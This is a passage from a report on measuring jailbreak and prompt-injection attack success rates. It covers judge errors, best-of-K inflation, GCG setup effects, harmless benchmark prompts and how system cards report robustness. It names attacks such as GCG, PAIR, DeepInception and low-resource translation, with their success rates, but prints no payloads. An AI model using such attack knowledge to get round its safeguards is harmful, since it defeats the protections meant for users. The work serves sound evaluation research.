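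According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when the TPR and FPR are close together. With a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40%, it multiplies the standard error of the measured rate by at least five. The correction can also produce impossible rates. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, a measured rate of 6% becomes −5%, which has to be reported as zero.

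Using one set of error rates for every model assumes that the judge has the same error rates on all of them. If it doesn't, the correction can make a comparison worse. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, averaging the judge's error rates over the two systems gives a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 23%. Correcting with these averages changes the two results from 60% and 46% to 62% and 38%, which widens the false gap from 14 points to 23. The labels used to estimate the error rates therefore have to come from each model and attack in the comparison.

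A simpler correction multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its "success" labels that are right. Gao (2026) recommends this in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses it. In the worked example, the precision is 22.5/30 = 75%, so the corrected rate is 22.5%. The correction removes the false positives but does not add back the successes that the judge missed.

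Precision also depends on how common successes are. For a defence with a true rate of 5%, the same judge would measure 14%, with a precision of 32%. Multiplying that 14% by the earlier precision of 75% would give 10.5%, about twice the true rate.

### False positives over many attempts

A small false-positive rate in the judge inflates a best-of-K success rate much more than an average one. If an attack never works and the judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, the average success rate is about 1% however many attempts there are. But if the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success on a prompt after K attempts is 1 − 0.99^K, which is about 10% for ten attempts and 63% for 100. If the errors are concentrated on certain prompts, fewer prompts are affected.

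Nguyen and colleagues collected 100 responses from Llama 2 7B to each of 50 harmful requests, with no jailbreak added. Keyword matching, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, gave a best-of-100 rate of 100%. A trained classifier gave 80%, a language-model judge gave 50%, and one researcher's informal reading gave about 42%. Some responses that passed the keyword test were incoherent text containing words from the request.

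Beyer and colleagues recommend checking apparent successes by hand, especially for attacks that make many attempts. A prompt counts as a success in a best-of-K rate if at least one response is a real success, so a reviewer can start with the most convincing response to each prompt and read others only if that one is a false positive.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that evaluations become more reliable when researchers collect several flagged responses per prompt. With a false positive rate of 1% and 100 attempts, requiring three flagged responses instead of one would lower the chance of a false success from 63% to 8%. This stricter rule would also exclude prompts on which the attack works, but only rarely, so the result would no longer be a best-of-100 rate.

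### The same attacks under different judges

In their main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, with the same 50 requests and the same three ways of judging. The table shows results for four of the attacks, averaged over the models.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into little-used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
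| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranks first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and last under the language-model judge. The researchers read the 50 Vicuna responses that their selection model had picked for the translation attack and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. These responses contain no refusal phrase, but they don't answer the request.

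No single adjustment would reconcile the columns, because the trained classifier is stricter than the language-model judge on DeepInception and more lenient on translation. The language-model judge is not a neutral reference either, since Nguyen and colleagues did not check it against human labels. The model behind it, Qwen3-30B, also wrote the persuasive rewordings, which it scored highest of all the attacks. Vicuna was still the easiest model to jailbreak under all three scoring methods.

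Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges, HarmBench's classifier and the StrongREJECT judge, on a much larger scale. They ran ten attacks on 25 models with 300 HarmBench requests and had both judges label all 5,269,564 responses. StrongREJECT consistently gave lower success rates, as its stricter definition would suggest. The gap varied by attack and by model, reaching 25 points for some attacks and 24 points for some models, so the choice of judge could affect rankings.

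With so many responses, sampling chance explains almost none of the gaps between judges. The experiment had no human labels, so it cannot show which judge was more accurate. It also counted an attack as successful if any candidate along the way was judged successful. False positives accumulate under that rule, so the gaps might be smaller in a test with one response per prompt.

### Changes in the attack's code and budget

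Two teams can also get different success rates because they set up the same attack differently. Beyer and colleagues ran the string-search attack GCG against Llama 3.1 8B on 100 HarmBench prompts. They varied details that papers often leave out:

| Setup | ASR |
|---|---|
| Meta's recommended chat template, strict token filter, 16-bit numbers | 77% |
| Hugging Face's default chat template | 85% |
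| Token filter from a widely used GCG implementation | 78% |
| Filter that allows unusual characters | 73% |
| 8-bit numbers | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

Each row after the first changes one detail of the first row's setup. The chat template is the fixed text and markers placed around a user's message. The system message contains standing instructions to the model. The token filter prevents the search from using strings a real user could not type.

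Leaving out the system message goes against the developer's instructions, so the fair range is 71% to 85%. Some of that spread may be due to chance, since the comparison gives only one result per setup. Based on the repeat-run experiments, the highest and lowest results from five attack runs on 100 prompts would typically differ by about six points through chance alone. But those experiments used different attacks, and GCG's results may vary more or less.

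A second experiment found a larger effect from a minor coding detail. Llama 2 begins each response with a whitespace token. The GCG attack succeeded on 91% of prompts when its code allowed for this token and on 63% when it did not. A team with the faulty code could average over many seeds and still report a precise figure near 63%. A defence tested with that code would look much stronger than it is.

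Some of these choices have no right answer. An 8-bit model and a 16-bit model are slightly different systems, so 71% and 77% may both be accurate. A researcher makes an error by taking one figure from an earlier paper, measuring the other, and attributing the difference to a new attack or defence.

Nguyen and colleagues also changed the number of attempts allowed. They first tested two attacks on Vicuna, allowing DeepInception one response per request and a rewriting attack up to 25. Under the language-model judge, rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests and DeepInception on 32%. When they allowed each attack at most five responses, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. Both gaps between the attacks are more than three standard errors, so the choice of 50 requests is unlikely to explain the reversal. However, the change also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one,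 so the experiment cannot show how much of its drop came from having fewer attempts.

### Test prompts that are not harmful

Some requests in jailbreak test sets are harmless, so answering them is not a safety failure. Suppose 20 of 100 prompts are harmless and the model always answers them, while an attack works on a quarter of the other 80. The measured success rate is 40%, but the true rate on harmful requests is 25%, and averaging over more seeds will not reveal the difference.

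Chouldechova and colleagues tried plain resampling on 160 prompts from a large published comparison of jailbreaks. With no attack, the models in that comparison answered up to 52% of these prompts, and more than 80% in some categories. One supposedly harmful prompt asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues also checked the ten prompts on political activities against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. They found that answering would clearly break the policy for one prompt, be borderline for seven, and be clearly acceptable for two. Several of the ten ask only whether the model can do something. The original comparison had concluded that models were especially vulnerable in this category.

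Harmless prompts can distort comparisons between models as well. If both models answer them, the prompts add equally to both rates and dilute the real difference. If one model refuses them because it is overcautious, that model will look safer. Comparisons between categories of harm can also mislead, because nobody has checked that the prompts in each category are equally difficult.

AdvBench also contains disputed requests. Beyer and colleagues mention questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries, and suggest limiting test sets to content that most or all developers consider harmful. Policies also change. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) found that even newer models comply with some unaltered JailbreakBench requests, and suggests that these requests may no longer break current policies.

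GuidedBench, the 200-question benchmark discussed earlier, keeps only requests that modern models refuse when asked directly. This removes most harmless prompts. It can also remove harmful requests that models answer too readily, and a safety test should count those answers as failures.

### How large an effect has to be

Beyer and colleagues also give counterarguments to their own criticisms. Researchers keep developing better judges with more precise definitions of success, newer datasets such as StrongREJECT choose their prompts more carefully, and a large enough effect will show up even in an imperfect test. They add that research on image generation advanced quickly despite criticism of its standard metrics.

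There is some evidence that the better judges are accurate. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two datasets. The best, JADES, splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of one dataset and 95.2% of the other, with false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. The developers of JADES created the first dataset, but JADES also came first on the second, which a different team created.

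Other judges do much worse. Gao tested four judges on 596 human-labelled responses. HarmBench's classifier found 97.4% of the real successes, but its other published figures imply a false-positive rate of about 16%. Three small general-purpose models found between 6% and 65% of the successes, though Gao did not try to improve their instructions.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that four judges did little better than chance on 6,642 human-labelled responses. This result doesn't measure the judges' accuracy on a full evaluation, because the sample contains only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. It leaves out the plain refusals that make up most of an evaluation and are easy to label. However, the flagged responses determine the success rate, and people rated 5,205 of them harmless.

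*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) checked whether judge errors would have changed its conclusions. A person labelled 250 responses from four experimental conditions and agreed with the judge on 80% of them. Replacing the judge's labels with the human ones would have changed the success rates by −3.4 to +7.2 points but left the main rankings the same.

The correction formula can show whether judge error could explain a measured effect. Suppose human labels put a judge's TPR between 80% and 95% and its FPR between 2% and 10%, and both may differ between the systems being compared. If a defence lowers the measured rate from 60% to 10%, the true rate was at least 59% before and at most 10% after, so the defence clearly works. If it lowers the measured rate from 30% to 25%, the true rate was between 24% and 36% before and between 18% and 29% after. These ranges overlap, so the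 defence may have done nothing, even if thousands of prompts make the five-point drop statistically significant.

Beyer and colleagues propose that anyone introducing an attack or defence check about 100 of the judge's labels by hand. If the attack actually failed in 50 of those responses and the judge labels five of them as successes, the estimated FPR is 10%, with a Wilson interval from 4% to 21%. A sample of this size can catch a judge that breaks down on a new attack, as keyword matching did on translations, but it is too small to support a claim about a difference of five percentage points.

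## Surveys of published practice: what researchers, laboratories and governments report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduce benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

The review started with 46,114 papers from six machine learning and language processing conferences held between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model narrowed them to 522, and 29 experts kept 445. The 16% figure is generous because it counts any uncertainty estimate, correct or not, even an unlabelled "±" over three seeds.

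The reviewers' answers also contain some error. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect, across all questions. On a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to giving the same answer 76% of the time, though spotting a statistical test is probably easier than most of the judgments they had to make.

Bean and colleagues also recorded how each benchmark's developers chose their questions. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling, and 7.0% used random sampling alone. An error bar meant to cover similar questions assumes that the questions were drawn at random, so for most of these benchmarks it would need a caveat even if the developers had calculated one.

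None of this is specific to jailbreaks. About 8% of the benchmarks (36 papers) concerned alignment, and the review excluded papers that test a new attack on an existing benchmark, as most jailbreak papers do. Beyer and colleagues write that safety evaluations "rarely" report uncertainty, but they give no count. They name one exception, a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, and calculate that some of its key results would be inconclusive at the 5% level if those results were based only on public datasets.

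Surveys of reporting practice do not measure how many published conclusions are wrong. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, interprets the 16% figure to mean that many comparisons lack the analysis needed to support strong claims, not that all the differences are noise. A paper that reports success rates of 90% for one attack and 10% for another on 100 prompts is almost certainly right about which is stronger on those prompts, even without a statistical test, while a paper that reports a narrow interval may be wrong if its judge is biased. To count the errors, someone would have to rerun the experiments from a random sample of papers.

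### What the error bars in laboratories' charts mean

AI companies have started to put error bars on their charts more often, but the bars are usually narrower than readers assume. Arawjo looked at recent examples in a blog post, *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, and found that almost all of them used bars extending one standard error either side of the result. Such a bar contains the true value about 68% of the time, and a 95% interval is roughly twice as wide.

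Many of the bars had no clear label. Scale AI printed a "±" without an explanation and called it a "range" on its full leaderboard. Google DeepMind did label the standard errors it gave for a mathematics system. The only 95% intervals Arawjo found were from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. These are charts that one researcher happened to see, mostly about capabilities rather than jailbreaks, so they show that the practice is common but can't be used to estimate its frequency.

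Readers who compare error bars by eye make opposite mistakes depending on the type of bar. If two independent results have equal standard errors and their one-standard-error bars just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.16, which is weak evidence. If their 95% intervals just touch, the p-value is about 0.006. Readers can't tell these cases apart unless they know which type of bar the chart uses.

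Anthropic labeled some recent results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Arawjo objects that the bars could be either standard errors or confidence intervals. The phrase "within problems" also suggests that Anthropic resampled the attempts at each problem and kept the list of problems fixed. If so, the bars show how much the results would vary if the test were rerun on the same problems, but they leave out variation from the choice of problems, which is often the larger source of error.

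Arawjo recommends labelled 95% intervals, preferably with shading that fades towards the 99% and 99.9% limits. In experiments, people drew more accurate conclusions from an earlier version of this design than from bar charts with ordinary error bars. Ordinary error bars encourage people to treat the end of the bar as a sharp boundary.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection in system cards

A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, has several tests of jailbreaks and of prompt injection. (OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November.) Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, gives prompt-injection results by number of attempts, according to the news site VentureBeat. The scoring rules differ even within one card:

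| Test | What the developer reports | Equivalent attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, fixed set of jailbreaks | Share of attacks that the model refused | 100% minus the average rate |
| OpenAI, jailbreaks over several turns | Share of cases with no unsafe help in n attempts | 100% minus the best-of-n rate |
| OpenAI, indirect prompt injection | Defender's success rate, averaged over queries | 100% minus the average rate per query |
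| OpenAI, prompt injections collected by the security company Gray Swan | Chance of at least one success in 1, 10 or 15 attempts | Best-of-1, best-of-10 and best-of-15 |
| Anthropic, prompt injection on Opus 4.6 | Share of attacks that got through by a given attempt, up to 200 | Best-of-K |

In the multi-turn test, OpenAI's model "succeeds only if it avoids unsafe assistance across all n attacks". This is a best-of-n rule for the attacker, who needs only one success, so it represents a persistent attacker and gets stricter as n grows.

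OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for the fixed set of jailbreaks, but its description omits the number of prompts and the formula. Both matter when a model refuses almost everything, because the usual normal-approximation interval is then too narrow. OpenAI also states that it ran the jailbreak tests without the additional safeguards that protect the public product, so the refusal rates describe the model alone.

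The intervals cannot correct for how OpenAI built the test set. OpenAI had attacker models write prompts designed to jailbreak earlier GPT models, and it tells readers to expect lower refusal rates from those models as a result. Suppose 10% of all possible attacks succeed against an old model and 10% succeed against a new one, independently. If the test set contained only attacks that succeed against the old model, the success rate would be 100% for the old model and 10% for the new one. The new model would look far safer, even though the two are equally safe overall. OpenAI's selection was probably less extreme, but it could account for part of the improvement over older models.

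OpenAI did include a useful data split. Half of the prompts in each of these tests came from an attacker model whose output OpenAI had not used in training. This tests whether the defence works against an unfamiliar attacker, provided readers can see the results for that half separately. If the model refused 99% of familiar attacks and 91% of unfamiliar ones, the 95% average would hide the difference.

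Comparisons between companies are harder still. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that its Mythos 5 model had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan. OpenAI's test used 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions in early 2026. Ranking the two companies' models would require testing both on the same version of the benchmark, with the same number of attempts and the same safeguards. OpenAI cautions against comparing scores even across its own system cards, because its graders, datasets and policies change.

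### Official guidance and software

The US standards agency NIST issued two documents on evaluation in early 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, AI 800-2, and invited comments until 31 March. The voluntary guide is for technical staff who test language models and AI agents. It covers defining the aim of an evaluation, choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST describes consistent practices in this field as "only beginning to emerge".

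The other document, AI 800-3, is the statistical report that distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of questions. NIST asks evaluators to state which of these they are estimating, to choose a statistical model explicitly and to disclose its assumptions. It demonstrates one option, the generalized linear mixed model, on 22 language models and three benchmarks. In its simplest form, the model gives each system an ability and each question an easiness, and assumes:

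log[p / (1 − p)] = ability + easiness

Here p is the chance that the system answers the question correctly. For a jailbreak test, p would be the chance that the attack succeeds, and the two terms would be the weakness of the model under attack and the easiness of the prompt. The evaluator usually assumes that easiness follows a bell curve and estimates its spread from all the results together. In NIST's tests, this method and a simple average gave similar estimates of accuracy on the wider population, but this method gave narrower intervals.

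The narrower intervals depend on the additional assumptions. A jailbreak test may have one group of prompts that never work and another group that always work, and a bell curve may describe such a set poorly. NIST's benchmarks measured knowledge and reasoning, so evaluators would need to check the fit before using the method for jailbreaks.

The same model also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated attempts at the same question. NIST compares two sets of reasoning tasks, on each of which a group of language models averaged about 83%. On questions about tables of data, the models' scores varied less between attempts at the same question, and more from one question to the next, than they did on questions about whether an argument is valid. Repeated attempts would therefore narrow the error bar more on the argument questions.

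Evaluators can repeat tests in Inspect, the free evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute. Its "epochs" setting controls how many times the program runs each prompt, and the default is one. A "reducer" combines the repeats into one score per prompt. The default reducer is the mean, which gives the average success rate. If a successful attack scores 1, the maximum gives a best-of-K rate. Under the same scoring, "at least k" gives an all-of-K rate when k equals the number of repeats.

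Inspect combines the repeats before it calculates a standard error, so five responses to each of 100 prompts count as 100 observations rather than 500. This avoids the pooling mistake by default, but the evaluator still has to specify which prompts share a template, and the standard error is zero if no attack succeeds. How the evaluator writes the task also determines whether a repeat includes a new attack search or only a new response to the same attack.

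### Why single runs persist

Finding an effective attack often takes far more computing than testing it. Beyer and colleagues count 256,000 forward passes per prompt for GCG, plus 500 backward passes to calculate how to change the attack string. They count 60,000 forward passes for PAIR, in which the model under test and the model that rewords the request each generate 60 replies of 500 tokens. A judge also has to score PAIR's results. Five GCG runs on each of 100 prompts would take 128 million forward passes.

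This is a good reason not to repeat every search, but not to leave out error bars, which can be calculated from a single run with no further computing. Drawing extra responses would also take little computing. Four more 500-token responses to each finished GCG prompt would add 2,000 forward passes, less than 1% of the search. They would average out the randomness in the model's responses, but not the variation between searches.

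Beyer and colleagues found that GCG can reach substantial success rates with far fewer steps than the default, so a shorter search could free up compute for repeated runs. The results would then describe the shorter attack, so a paper has to report the budget. Beyer and colleagues want researchers to compare attacks at either the same budget or the same success rate, because most papers report only the setting with the highest success rate their resources allow.

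Defenders of small tests also point out that detecting a large effect takes few prompts. Beyer and colleagues cite work in which attacks adapted to each model reached very high success rates on 50 prompts. If an attack succeeds on all 50, the Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 93% to 100%. That is ample evidence against a claim that the model resists jailbreaks, and a second run would be unlikely to change the conclusion.

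The same 50 prompts cannot rank strong attacks. If one attack succeeds on all 50 and another on 48, a test that treats the results as independent gives a p-value of about 0.5. A small test is also much better at showing that a defence fails than that it works, because a few successful attacks prove a weakness, while none in 50 is still consistent with a true success rate of 6%. The argument for small tests therefore applies to many papers about attacks but few about defences.

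Incentives are harder to change. Beyer and colleagues report that researchers often write their own code instead of using shared evaluation toolkits because they find the toolkits inflexible, unreliable or too complicated. Maintaining a toolkit earns little academic credit, so these problems persist. A researcher who adds error bars may also find that a new method no longer clearly beats the old one.

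Beyer and colleagues propose that conference organisers write standards into the reviewing guidelines and that reviewers reject papers that do not meet them. Two large conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, have begun to do this. Beyer and colleagues want guidelines tailored to each field, because researchers take unrealistic or irrelevant ones less seriously. Researchers could easily satisfy a rule that only requires error bars by reporting a "±" that readers cannot interpret. Requiring them to publish the judged outcome of every attempt would be more useful, since readers could then calculate whichever rate and interval they need.

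### Reading published result lines

OpenAI reports that robustness to indirect prompt injection "climbed from 96.23% to 99.79%", averaged per query. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about an eighteenfold drop. The two decimal places don't show how large the test was, since 475 successful defences out of 476 would also round to 99.79%. With a test of that size, the 95% interval for the attack success rate would run from 0.04% to 1.2%.

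A reader also can't tell from the line what a persistent attacker could do. With 100 independent attempts at each target, an average success rate of 0.21% could mean that the attacker breaks anywhere from 0.21% of the targets, if the same ones always give way, to 19%, if all are equally vulnerable. An average over queries can also hide a successful attack. If an attacker fails 99 times and then succeeds, the defender's success rate per query is still 99%.

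The Gray Swan result in the same card is more informative. OpenAI gives an estimated success rate of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol over 15 attempts per scenario, on 1,810 attacks. It also reports the scoring rule and the source of the attacks, but not how many separate behaviours the attacks target. Readers need that number because OpenAI averages over behaviours, and attacks on the same behaviour probably succeed or fail together.

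This hardly affects the conclusion, because the 18.5-point gap would be about 2.5 standard errors even with only 50 independent behaviours. The cause of the gap is less certain, because OpenAI says it tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled but does not say whether it did the same for Sol. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the safeguards rather than the model.

VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show why it is useful to report results at several numbers of attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If every scenario had the same 17.8% chance per attempt, an attacker would break 99% of them within 25 attempts. About a fifth were still unbroken after 200 attempts without safeguards, so the scenarios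 must differ greatly in difficulty.

Readers have to infer the number of scenarios from the percentages. The smallest number that could produce both 78.6% and 57.1% is 14, with 11 and 8 broken. With 14 scenarios, the 95% intervals would be 52% to 92% and 33% to 79%. Even if the safeguards protected three scenarios and exposed none, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.25, which is too high to show that they helped. With 28 scenarios, the same percentages could give a p-value of 0.03.

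Among research papers, Alotaibi and Ahmed's comes close to fully reporting its result of 74% for an attack on Vicuna. It gives the number of requests, runs and verdicts per response. Its interval is slightly too narrow, but readers can correct it using the published correlation between runs. The result applies only to one model and to requests like those in JailbreakBench.

### A complete result line

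The worked case with 100 prompts and an average success rate of 35% can serve as a model. The names and the judge's error rates here are invented:

> Attack A succeeded in 175 of 500 attempts on model M (35%; 95% interval for similar prompts, 27% to 43%). The test used all 100 prompts in benchmark B. The attack's settings came from 25 separate development prompts, with no near-duplicates between the two sets. Each prompt was tested with five complete searches, each using a new seed and producing one response at temperature 1. The 35% is an average over attempts, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points between runs. At least one of the five attempts succeeded on 49% of prompts, and all five succeeded on 21%. Model J judged the responses at temperature 0. Compared with human labels from this test, it found 45 of 50 real successes and wrongly flagged 5 of 50 real failures. Correcting for these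 errors gives a success rate of 31% (95% interval, 19% to 44%). The interval for the 35% uses the Wilson method and counts the 500 correlated attempts as 136 independent ones, while the interval for the corrected rate uses a normal approximation.

If the researchers had trained a defence themselves, the line would also need the number of training runs and the spread between them.

Only the first sentence fits in a results table, and the rest can go in the caption or an appendix. If the researchers also publish the 500 outcomes as a table of prompts and runs, readers can recalculate everything except the judge's error rates and the corrected success rate, which also require the human labels.
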